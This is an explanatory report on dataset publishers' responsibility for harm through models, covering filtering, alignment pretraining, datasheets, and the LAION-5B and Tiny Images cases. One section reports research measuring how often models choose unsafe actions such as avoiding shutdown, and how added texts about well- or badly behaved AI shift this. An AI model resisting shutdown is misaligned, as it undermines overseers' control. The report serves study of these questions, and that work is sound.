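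The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. A classifier used by the makers of the Pile, another corpus, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A quality filter that kept text resembling pages popular on Reddit removed 45% of the sentences but left 69.3% of those that the other filters flagged as toxic. Filtering for performance can even increase bias, as the experiments with CLIP models showed.

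### When toxic text helps

Filtering out all toxic text, and nothing else, might not lead to the least toxic model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models, with about a billion weights, on C4, a fairly clean dataset, plus text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%.

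The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Another was DPO, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minorities and other groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
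| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Training on 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but every treated model less toxic. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, steering became less effective, though it still worked better than on the model trained without 4chan text. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially after training on 4chan, but weak steering had little effect on this.

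Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity poorly. If each concept corresponds to a direction *v* (of length 1) in the model's internal activity, then

entanglement of concept *i* = the largest value of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| for any other concept *j*.

An entanglement of 1 means two concepts share a direction, so a developer can't suppress one without affecting the other. In a toy model that had to fit 12 concepts into four dimensions, a concept became less entangled as its examples became more common. Toxicity may behave the same way in a language model, which would explain why steering worked better after training on 4chan.

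This seems to conflict with the success of filtering in biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because filtering removes knowledge more easily than tendencies. A model can't work out precise scientific facts that it has never read, and only a small part of the training data contains them. Rudeness requires no special knowledge, so a model can be rude without having read much abuse. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering works better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

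How a publisher filters data can affect how well a developer's later safety training works. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained without medical words and phrases refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained without medical documents learned the distinction poorly and refused many ordinary requests too.

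### Adding text instead of removing it

A publisher worried about tendencies might do better to add good examples, which made models safer in *Alignment Pretraining*. The same experiment also tested removal, using questions in which an AI system must choose between a safe action and a tempting unsafe one, such as avoiding shutdown. For one model, a blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining corpus, leaving almost no text about AI. Others were trained on the full corpus plus about 1% more text, written by AI, in which AI systems behave well or badly. The table shows how often each model chose the unsafe action before any later training.

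| Pretraining data | Questions matched by the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |

Removing harmful material helped, but much less than adding documents, which often describe an AI system that considers the unsafe action and rejects it. The filtered model, by contrast, was trained on almost no text about AI systems in such situations. The model trained on extra bad examples was also safer than the unfiltered model after both had the same later training. As with the 4chan text, the harmful material may have made the bad behaviour easier to correct.

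The method lowered scores on tests of general ability by an average of 2–4 percentage points. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each version, and they tested behavior by having models choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The added text also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Even so, the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* reports that Anthropic now uses the method.

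Publishers can also combine the two approaches. *Safety Pretraining* describes a pipeline that removes some unsafe text, rewrites some in a safer context and adds examples of refusals. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of their tokens, and inserted a short comment into each. In the comments, an AI-written character reflects on the text in light of a set of written principles. They added similar comments to an equal amount of harmless text.

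3-billion-parameter models trained on these comments throughout pretraining followed the principles better than models trained on filtered data, and chose fewer risky actions in new dilemmas. The benefit shrank when later training did not teach the model to speak as the same character. A publisher could release the commented text but would have to rely on the developer to train the model to speak as that character.

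### One ingredient among many

Chen and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues and the Evo 2 team filtered all of their models' pretraining data, but a publisher usually filters only one source. If the publisher of the scientific PDFs in Olmo 3 had removed every dangerous paper, the model could still have learned the same facts from the web pages that made up most of the mix. Filtering one source helps most when the dangerous material is rare elsewhere, as specialist data often is, or when the other publishers filter too.

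The publisher also doesn't know what happens after pretraining. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered sexual content and personal details out of their corpus themselves, trained a second model specially for safety, and combined what the two models had learned. A developer like this may be able to make good use of some toxic text. Another may release the pretrained model without any safety training, which was the only case in the 4chan experiment where toxic text made the model worse. The publisher may never find out which kind of developer used its data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones usually describe their filtering only in general terms, if at all.

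No single version of the data suits every developer, because the value of harmful material also depends on the model's purpose. Someone building a hate-speech classifier needs abusive posts, including subtle ones, and harmless posts in minority dialects so that the classifier doesn't mistake dialect for abuse. Li and colleagues found that models became steadily better at recognising toxic text as the share of 4chan text increased. They also cite earlier work by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at this task. But a small company that wants a polite chatbot and can't afford much safety training is probably better off without the abusive posts.

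Downstream developers may also have different budgets. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concludes that, with enough computing power, no existing filter is likely to produce a more capable model than unfiltered Common Crawl would. The paper covers quality filters, not safety filters, but its result gives well-funded developers a reason to prefer the fullest version available.

### Filtering once or publishing labels

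A publisher can keep the documents and publish a label or score for each, so that users decide what to remove. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes an early version of this approach, the OSCAR 22.01 corpus. Its documents were annotated, and adult pages were identified with a blocklist of about 3.7 million entries, of a kind that schools use to control internet access. Dodge and colleagues offered a simpler choice by hosting three versions of C4: one with all the filters, one without the word list and one with almost no filtering.

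With labels, the developer of the hate-speech classifier can keep what the chatbot's developer removes, and each can set its own threshold. If an audit finds that the labels penalise a dialect, the publisher can correct them, whereas developers who received only the filtered version can't recover the missing text. Some safety methods also need the harmful documents. Minder and colleagues wrote their comments on such documents, and *DETER* (2026) uses filtered-out documents to train a model away from the knowledge they contain.

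Filtering once, before release, also protects users of models whose developers would never look at the labels. It saves developers from each repeating the work, although the saving is modest for a large developer. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but their whole filtering run still took about a day and a half on 80 specialised processors, which a hobbyist may not have.

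Labels can also be misused. A score for weapons information would help a careful developer remove the most dangerous documents, but it would also make them easier for anyone else to find. Labels also give no protection if the developer trains on the labelled documents anyway because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a model trained on harmful text with a warning tag still learns its content.

The evidence therefore favours treating different kinds of material differently. A publisher should remove illegal images and exposed personal details, which do harm even without a model. Removal is also the better choice for specialised weapons knowledge, which few developers need and which filtering has been shown to suppress. For insults, sexual language and political extremism, the publisher can keep the documents and publish scores from more than one classifier, along with each classifier's error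 rates by dialect. It can still make a filtered version the default download, so that developers who want the toxic text have to ask for it.

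## Do datasheets and provenance records warn the people who need warning?

A publisher that keeps abusive posts in its data and labels them relies on developers to use the labels. It also relies on developers when a problem can't be filtered out, such as a shortage of photographs of dark skin. Publishers usually tell developers about such problems in a document released with the dataset. If these documents work, a publisher might do its duty by writing a good one.

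### What a datasheet contains

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), first circulated in 2018, proposed the best-known format. It borrowed the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, and how they will distribute and maintain it.

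The questions about uses are the most relevant to harm through a model. The creators list the tasks that people have used the data for and others it might suit. They describe anything about its contents or collection that could lead a later user to treat people unfairly, for instance by stereotyping them or serving some groups worse. They also say what the user could do to prevent this, and name any tasks that nobody should use the data for.

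Gebru and colleagues tested drafts of their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. They also worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they oppose filling in datasheets automatically. They want creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, so a datasheet can do some good even if no developer reads it.

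Suppose a hospital group publishes 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, each labelled as cancerous or harmless. The table shows two ways the group could fill in part of the datasheet.

| Subject | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment | Some groups may be under-represented. | Only 200 photographs show dark skin, and only 12 of those show melanoma. A classifier will probably miss more cancers on dark skin, and 12 cases are too few to measure how many. |
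| Misleading patterns | Images may contain artefacts. | Clinic A took 6,000 photographs (40% cancerous) and clinic B took 4,000 (5% cancerous). Only clinic A circled lesions in pen, so a classifier may learn to look for pen marks. The "clinic" column shows where each photograph comes from. |
| Precautions | Users should take appropriate care. | Many patients appear several times. Use the "patient number" column to keep all of a patient's photographs in either the training set or the test set. |
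| Tasks to avoid | Not validated for clinical use. | Do not use this data to build an app that tells people whether to see a doctor. Staff photographed only lesions that a doctor already found suspicious. |

The vague entries would be true of almost any medical dataset, so a developer can't act on them. From the useful ones, a developer can learn what is likely to go wrong and often how to check for it. For example, a developer who knows the number of melanomas can work out how little a good test result would mean. With only 12, a tool that misses one melanoma in five would still catch them all about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

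Pen marks have misled real skin-lesion classifiers. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) reports that chest drains have also misled software that looks for collapsed lungs. A careful developer might notice pen marks in the pictures, but the pictures don't show that a doctor had already found every lesion suspicious. The developer can learn that only from the publisher.

### Cards, machine-readable records and divided duties

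Hugging Face provides a template for a shorter document called a dataset card. The template includes a section called "Considerations for Using the Data", with space for social impact, biases and other limitations. The card appears on the dataset's page, so any warnings in it are where people download the data.

*Croissant* (2024) describes a computer-readable format for documenting datasets. The publisher enters the dataset's name, version, files and structure in standard fields, which build on a vocabulary websites already use to describe datasets. An extension adds fields for responsible AI. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains that search engines can find a dataset documented in this format wherever it is hosted, and common training software can load it directly. In principle, software could also copy a warning from these fields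 whenever someone adds the dataset to a larger collection.

Someone still has to write the warning. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found many documentation fields empty on Hugging Face and Kaggle, another large dataset-sharing site, even though both support Croissant. *CroissantMiner* (2026) proposes extracting the metadata automatically. That would save publishers work, but it would no longer prompt them to reflect, as Gebru and colleagues wanted, and software can't extract a limitation that nobody has written down.

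The STANDING Together programme has written recommendations on health data for both publishers and developers. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how 194 participants from 25 countries, including members of the public, voted on drafts over several rounds. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who create and document datasets and 11 are for people who use them. Many in the first group pair naturally with one in the second.

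| Whoever documents the data should | Whoever uses the data should |
|---|---|
| List the groups in the data and any known to be missing | Identify groups the product could harm, and report its performance for each |
| State the dataset's purpose and any uses to avoid | Report how the product's purpose differs from the dataset's |
| Explain who chose the labels and how they could be biased | Report any use of characteristics such as race, or of proxies for them |
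| Disclose known and expected limitations, even when unsure that they matter | Report what those limitations mean for the product |

Alderman and colleagues mention a case that shows why both are necessary. An algorithm for allocating health care used patients' past costs to estimate how much care they needed. Because the health system had spent too little on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A publisher of such data could warn that equally ill patients had received unequal care. But costs are a good label for predicting next year's budget, and only the developer knew that this algorithm would use them to measure need.

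### What the audits found

Whether publishers supply good warnings is hard to measure, because no one has an official list of the warnings each dataset should carry. Licences are easier to check, since an auditor can compare the label on a hosting site with the terms the dataset's creators chose. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) did this for 1,858 datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections. With help from legal experts, the team searched papers, code repositories and hosting sites for the creators' terms.

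Hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences checked were in the wrong category of permitted use, and the site's label was often more permissive than the authors had intended. The auditors' search reduced the share of datasets without a known licence from over 72% to 30%. Many authors had therefore stated terms that did not appear on the page where people downloaded the data. A licence label is only a few words long, so a paragraph about pen marks and clinics would probably be no more likely to reach that page.

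The initiative has since extended its work to other media. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) credits the original sources of the datasets it covers, including a speech corpus from 1990. The people who made a corpus that old may now be hard to reach with questions about how they recorded it.

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a card with any text in it, but these datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% of the cards had something in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

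The popular cards still contained few warnings. The section "Considerations for Using the Data" made up 2.1% of their text, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70%. Yang and colleagues counted a section as complete if it contained any text, so "Some groups may be under-represented" would have counted. Kaggle's automatic scores have a similar weakness. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found problems even in datasets with a perfect "usability" score, and some gave their origin only as "uses internet sources".

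More recent audits suggest that documentation is still patchy. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no README file for 34.7% of the 3,338 datasets it sampled. Hugging Face keeps the dataset card in that file. Documentation can also be inconsistent. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports two cases in which a paper's abstract and methods section gave different sources for the data.

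Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, looked for real uses of datasheets and four similar formats, excluding Hugging Face cards, on GitHub and in papers that cited the formats. They found documents for only 254 datasets. These included 176 datasheets, 11 of which described health data. They analysed 1,332 papers that cited *Datasheets for Datasets*, and 64 of them contained or mentioned an actual datasheet.

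That is less than 5%, which understates how often publishers write datasheets, because many papers that cite the idea have no dataset to publish. The searches also date from 2024 and would have missed documents that companies keep private. Still, 254 is a very small number for formats that were by then two to six years old.

Heinke and colleagues also compared the formats with the STANDING Together recommendations, which they broke down into 51 pieces of information. The Healthsheet, a version of the datasheet made for health data, covers 29 of them. Thirteen of the 51, including how labelling may have introduced bias, are missing from all five formats. A publisher could therefore complete any of these formats without having to address the kind of problem that affected the health-care algorithm.

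Documenting a dataset thoroughly also takes a lot of work. Heinke and colleagues needed more than 15 people and over two months to complete a Healthsheet for their own diabetes dataset. They point out that publishers get no career or funding rewards for this work.

### Was there a warning when harm occurred?

Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Data Transparency*, tried to find out what the public could learn about the data behind AI systems that had caused concern. They began with 135 reports covering January 2022 to March 2024 from the AI Incidents Database, a public collection of news about AI failures. Removing duplicates and unclear cases left 54 systems.

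They could not identify the model involved in 29 of these, including most of the self-driving and facial recognition systems, so they couldn't look up its data. They scored the other 25 on ten kinds of information, such as the data's size, its sources and whether the developer had filtered out harmful material. The average score was 2 out of 10, and nine models scored zero. Developers disclosed something about the data sources for six models and the data's licences for none.

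These scores measure what developers told the public. A developer might have read an excellent datasheet and published nothing about it. One researcher also did all the scoring from public documents, without asking the companies to correct mistakes. The study therefore shows that outsiders usually couldn't trace an incident back to a dataset, but it doesn't show whether the developers had received a warning.

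Worth and colleagues also did not test whether better documentation would have prevented any of the incidents. It probably would not have for some systems in their sample, such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2.0. LAION had warned against using its raw data in products, and CompVis had repeated the warning in the model card for version 1, so Stability AI probably already knew of it. Provenance records would have been more useful afterwards, because when investigators found child sexual abuse images through LAION-5B, poor records made it difficult to establish which other models had used the dataset.

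A warning might have made more difference to the health-care algorithm. Reformulating the algorithm could reduce its bias, so a note about unequal spending could have led the developers to choose a different label if they had read it early enough.

Researchers have built medical models on datasets that had no provenance record. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, by Gibson, White and colleagues, investigates two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. QUT (2026), the Australian university where some of the team work, reports that the datasets met none of nine basic criteria for documenting where medical data comes from. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that researchers had published 124 papers with models built on the two datasets. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke,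 diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, doctors had probably used three of the models in practice, and developers had built another 11 into tools for computers or phones.

Anyone who looked for the source of the Kaggle stroke dataset would have found nothing, which should have been a warning. An explicit warning did not stop everyone either. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes a July 2026 preprint that justified using the dataset by saying that more than 100 papers had used it. The preprint took that figure from the research that had exposed the dataset as unreliable.

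The case suggests that many developers judge a dataset by its popularity. Practitioners also told Longpre and colleagues that they consider how many others have used a dataset when deciding whether it is too risky. The case doesn't prove that warnings are useless, since the datasets' own pages had no clear warning.

### Is a good warning enough?

The main argument that documentation is enough depends on what each party knows. Gebru and colleagues concede that a dataset's creators can't anticipate every use or misuse. Alderman and colleagues add that one can judge a dataset's bias only for a particular use. The imagined dataset's shortage of dark skin hardly matters for detecting blurred photographs, but it matters a great deal for a cancer-screening app in Nigeria.

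The app's developer knows who will use it and can test the finished model on them. If the publisher has disclosed the shortage, the developer can collect more photographs, restrict the app or abandon it. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises users to look for ethical problems beyond those that a dataset's creators mention. Withholding the dataset would take it away from developers who would have used it well.

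This argument assumes that the developer receives the warning, but people often copy data without it. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues searched Kaggle in May 2024 for copies and adaptations of ISIC, a public archive of skin-lesion images. They found 640 datasets totalling 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times the original's 38 gigabytes. Several versions with around 13,000 downloads each gave no source or licence.

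People who copy medical datasets often keep only the images and the diagnoses. A copy of the imagined dataset made this way would lack the "clinic" and "patient number" columns. A developer using that copy who tracked down the original datasheet would know about the pen marks and repeated patients but couldn't separate the photographs by clinic or patient.

Merging datasets causes similar losses. Longpre and colleagues point out that even when sources are well documented, their documentation is hard to combine into one readable document. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) could link only 68 of 2,406 datasets to the datasets they came from or contributed to. The EU now requires model providers to publish summaries of their training data, but these summaries need not repeat each source's warnings. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training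 Datasets* recommends that anyone who merges datasets disclose the whole chain of sources. Whoever releases a merged dataset is also a data publisher, so the original publisher is not solely at fault when a warning disappears.

A developer who receives a warning may not read it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, noted that nobody yet knew how engineers would use such measures, and most audits since have counted documents instead of readers. In Heinke and colleagues' survey, people who used health data rated the formats useful or very useful in 37 of 45 evaluations. But only 29 people responded, and they were probably more interested in documentation than most developers are.

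A developer may also read the terms and disregard them. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) gives the example of MegaFace, a collection of face photographs. Licences prohibited commercial use of 69% of the photographs, but companies obtained the dataset anyway. The people in the photographs had no say in this. Similarly, a patient whose melanoma is missed by an app never had the chance to read the datasheet.

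Honest warnings are also limited in what they can contain. A capacitor's datasheet reports tests of how the part behaves, and international standards specify how to run them. A dataset's datasheet mostly describes what is in the data, and Gebru and colleagues say that it isn't meant to prove even that the description is accurate. *SIEVE* (2025) notes that datasets still lack certification that a machine could verify. Even accurate counts, like those of the women among the surgeons, don't give the finished model's error rates. The developer can measure those rates, so this objection to relying on warnings is serious only when the developer doesn't know what to test for.

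Unsafe behaviour is the harder case because the data may show no sign of it. A datasheet for number lists written by an owl-loving model could describe their length, format and range without revealing anything unusual. A record of which model wrote the lists, and with what instructions, would be more useful. The publisher may be the only one who knows this, and developers planning to fine-tune the same model would need it to know that they should take particular care. For AI-written data, provenance may therefore be a more important warning than composition.

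A good warning therefore seems sufficient when the publisher can expect developers to receive it and be able to act on it, as when a hospital gives its data directly to a medical device company. It is a less convincing defence for someone who posts files on a site where copies routinely lose their documentation. That publisher can make the main warning more likely to reach developers by repeating it in the data files and including a permanent identifier that leads back to the original. Hosts can also help, and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues recommend the example of PhysioNet, a medical data site whose editors check each submission and can send it back if expected information is missing.

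Few volunteers could find 15 people to work for two months, so it would be unreasonable to expect a full Healthsheet from every publisher. But a publisher could write the four useful entries in the skin-lesion datasheet after only a few counts and a conversation with the staff who took the photographs.

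## What have publishers of open datasets done when harm was found?

A datasheet's author can only warn of faults they know about. Publishers have often learned of serious faults from outsiders, after developers had already trained models on the data. When this happened to LAION, it took LAION-5B offline and released a cleaned version eight months later. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) permanently withdrew a dataset. Common Crawl has argued that its users are responsible for removing harmful material.

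### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION knew early on that its links might lead to illegal pictures. LAION (2023) says it had filtered for child sexual abuse images since August 2021, when it announced its first large dataset, LAION-400M. Two months later, Abeba Birhane and others published *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit that drew attention to misogyny, pornography and racist stereotypes in that dataset. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* reports that when a researcher asked about illegal material in LAION-5B, LAION's lead engineer replied that the team had tried to remove it but there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

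At least one developer, Google, took the general warning seriously. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that Google built its image generator Imagen on a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to release it, after an audit of the data found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

Nobody had counted the illegal pictures, partly because researchers can't legally search for them. In 2023, someone who suspected the dataset contained them, and had failed to get anyone to act, approached the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group. Its chief technologist, David Thiel, described the investigation to Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

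Thiel's team began in September with pictures that LAION's own detector had rated as most likely to be pornographic. They sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so the team never had to open the pictures. At the service's default limit of about five links a second, checking all 5.85 billion would have taken about 37 years, so the team had to choose which to check. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. The team then used LAION's embeddings to find pictures similar to the confirmed ones and sent those links to PhotoDNA too. They also ran a classifier made by Thorn, a child-safety charity, to find abuse images that were not yet on any list.

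Thiel (2023) published the results on 20 December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The team had found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and outside experts had validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what his team had found. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so earlier models may have learned from pictures that nobody can now examine.

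Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. LAION instead relied on its own image analyser and keywords such as "underage", a legal concept that such software doesn't recognise well.

LAION's own pornography detector had also scored nearly all the illegal pictures later identified above 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. When LAION eventually removed pictures scoring above 0.45, the dataset shrank by only 3%, so a cut-off of 0.95 would have removed even less. LAION had chosen to publish the scores and let developers decide what to remove. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion models trained on a broad selection that included high-scoring pictures.

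### Eight months of repair

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023 and urged anyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg only the day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. It argues that researchers should follow the usual practice in computer security and tell the affected organisation first, so that it can fix a flaw before others exploit it.

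The complaint seems reasonable, since an earlier warning would have let LAION take the links down sooner, though LAION could not have recalled copies that people had already downloaded. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that Stanford had also reported the links to child-protection bodies in the United States and Canada. Those reports matter because LAION's dataset contains only links. Deleting a link leaves the picture online, so the website hosting the picture must delete it to protect the child from people who don't use the dataset.

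In early 2023, LAION had computed fingerprints of the linked pictures to stop attackers from replacing them. To find the harmful links, it compared these fingerprints with 16.2 million fingerprints of images and links from two child-protection organisations, and with a list from Stanford, so its staff didn't have to look at any of the pictures.

| Source of the fingerprints | Fingerprints supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
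|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, as reported by LAION | | 2,236 |

The matches add up to 2,861, more than the 2,236 links LAION removed, so some links were presumably on more than one list. The two child-protection organisations account for at most 1,147 of the removed links, so LAION would have missed about half of them if it had used only those organisations' lists.

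LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of these links are probably dead, and says it refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands. But it is an upper bound only for exact copies of pictures on the lists, because changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint that LAION's method relied on. PhotoDNA can recognise a picture even after someone has resized it. LAION removed the links it could identify, but its comparison can't show how many illegal pictures remain.

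Publishing the cleaned dataset created another risk. If LAION had removed only the illegal links, anyone with the old version could have compared the two and obtained a list of links to abuse images. Thiel had worried about this during his investigation and concluded that such datasets needed more drastic changes. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million other links to pictures with high pornography scores and suspicious keywords, so only about one in 29,000 of the removed links led to a suspected abuse image. People who had made datasets from LAION-5B could also use the comparison to clean them.

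In August 2024, LAION released two versions of LAION-5B for research. Re-LAION-5B research omits 1.1% of the original pairs, and Re-LAION-5B research-safe omits 3.0%, including most of the pornography. Applicants for access to either version must give their affiliation and accept that the data may contain disturbing material. Human Rights Watch had also reported 399 links that might expose children's personal information. LAION could confirm this for only some of them, but removed every match as a precaution.

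The main drawbacks were therefore eight months without the dataset, a small loss of data and work for several organisations. The lists arrived between February and April 2024, so a publisher that already has fingerprints and willing partners could probably finish sooner. But those organisations might not have shared their lists with a small non-profit in 2022.

### What LAION accepts responsibility for

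LAION says it takes "full accountability" for the accuracy of its datasets but disclaims responsibility for the content behind the links. It also argues that a non-profit with limited resources can't clean up the public web alone. More than a year after LAION assembled the dataset, about 1,000 of its links still led to abuse images that child-protection bodies already knew about. LAION wants law enforcement to do more about the websites that host these images.

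Some of those hosts were large platforms such as Reddit and X. Thiel told Hendrix that platforms usually scan a picture when someone uploads it, so they can miss pictures posted before scanning began or before a child-protection body added them to its list. LAION was right that others shared the blame, but it didn't have to clean up the web to keep these links out of its own dataset.

LAION now agrees with its critics that even the best current filters are "not reliable enough" on their own, and it recommends that anyone who builds a dataset from the web get fingerprint lists from expert organisations. Thiel praised these improvements, according to Newsday. His broader criticism was that LAION should never have made the dataset so widely available. He told O'Brien and Hadero that a scrape of the whole internet, if made at all, should have stayed within a research operation unless its makers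 examined it much more rigorously before release.

### The models that had already learned from it

Repairing the dataset did not change the models already trained on the old version. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in those models, and that people had probably built thousands more from one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the previous couple of months, he had seen at least five cases of people apparently using such models to make fake nude or sexual images of real schoolchildren. "We can't take that back," an official at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero, because many people had the model on their own computers.

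Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of old models, though Newsday reports that a researcher had recently asked the company why the model was still available. A November 2024 case study by Thorn for Partnership on AI reported that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in certain criminal communities. Some offenders had also fine-tuned these models on real abuse images.

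It is unclear how much the illegal pictures in LAION-5B contributed to this ability. According to the Stanford report, they probably had some influence, but not necessarily a large one. A model trained on legal pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two, so a publisher could remove every illegal picture from a dataset and still supply what a model needs to generate new ones. The research-safe version of Re-LAION, which lacks most of the pornography, may therefore do more to prevent harm through a model than removing the 2,236 links. Removing those links was still necessary to deal with the harm in the data.

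Poor records make it hard to say which other models were affected. OpenAI told O'Brien and Hadero that it does not use LAION, but many other image generators derive from the dataset in some way.

### MIT's withdrawal of Tiny Images

LAION was able to repair its dataset, but the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images decided that they could not repair theirs, which had been online for more than a decade. In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman describe a collection of 79,302,017 pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels. They took 75,062 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and automatically downloaded pictures that search engines returned for each. They labelled each picture with the noun used to find it.

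The labels in 80 Million Tiny Images came from WordNet, which includes slurs. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found several slurs used as categories while examining how image datasets treat the people in them, in *Large image datasets*. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the same racial slur, and that other labels included "child molester". The dataset also contained sexual photographs taken without the subjects' consent.

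After the news site The Register asked MIT about the findings, the university took the dataset offline. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) quotes the creators' apology, in which they blame automatic collection and ask people to delete their copies. They explain that even checking by hand could not guarantee removing every offensive picture, because the pictures are so small that people often can't tell what they show.

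The offensive labels would have been much easier to find than the offensive pictures. At five seconds a word, one person could have read all 75,062 nouns in about 104 hours, before downloading anything. ImageNet, a highly influential collection of labelled pictures, also took its categories from WordNet. Its creators later reviewed its 2,832 categories of people and judged only 158 suitable to keep. Prabhu and Birhane point out that nobody had audited Tiny Images.

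Deleting only the worst categories would have left the non-consensual photographs under other labels, which is a good reason for withdrawing the whole dataset. The withdrawal took MIT little effort, but researchers lost a widely cited dataset and could no longer easily repeat earlier experiments. Deleting existing copies also depended on users' cooperation, and some withdrawn face datasets have kept circulating.

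Whether a model trained on Tiny Images learns racism and sexism depends on which pictures and labels the developer used, so The Next Web's claim that any such model learns them is too strong. CIFAR-10, a popular dataset for testing image classifiers, takes its pictures from Tiny Images but has its own labels, so a model trained on it doesn't learn to attach the slurs in the Tiny Images labels to people. A model trained on the original labels might learn to, and withdrawing the dataset would not change that model once it was trained.

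### Common Crawl's case for leaving material in

Common Crawl leaves hate speech in its archive on purpose, whereas MIT and LAION treated the faults in their datasets as mistakes. As Baack explains in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, this policy follows from the organisation's original aim. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, left Google in 2007 because he worried that Google's enormous store of data would give it a "monopoly of innovation". He wanted researchers and small companies to have similar data, and removing less of it keeps it useful for more purposes, such as measuring hate speech in a country.

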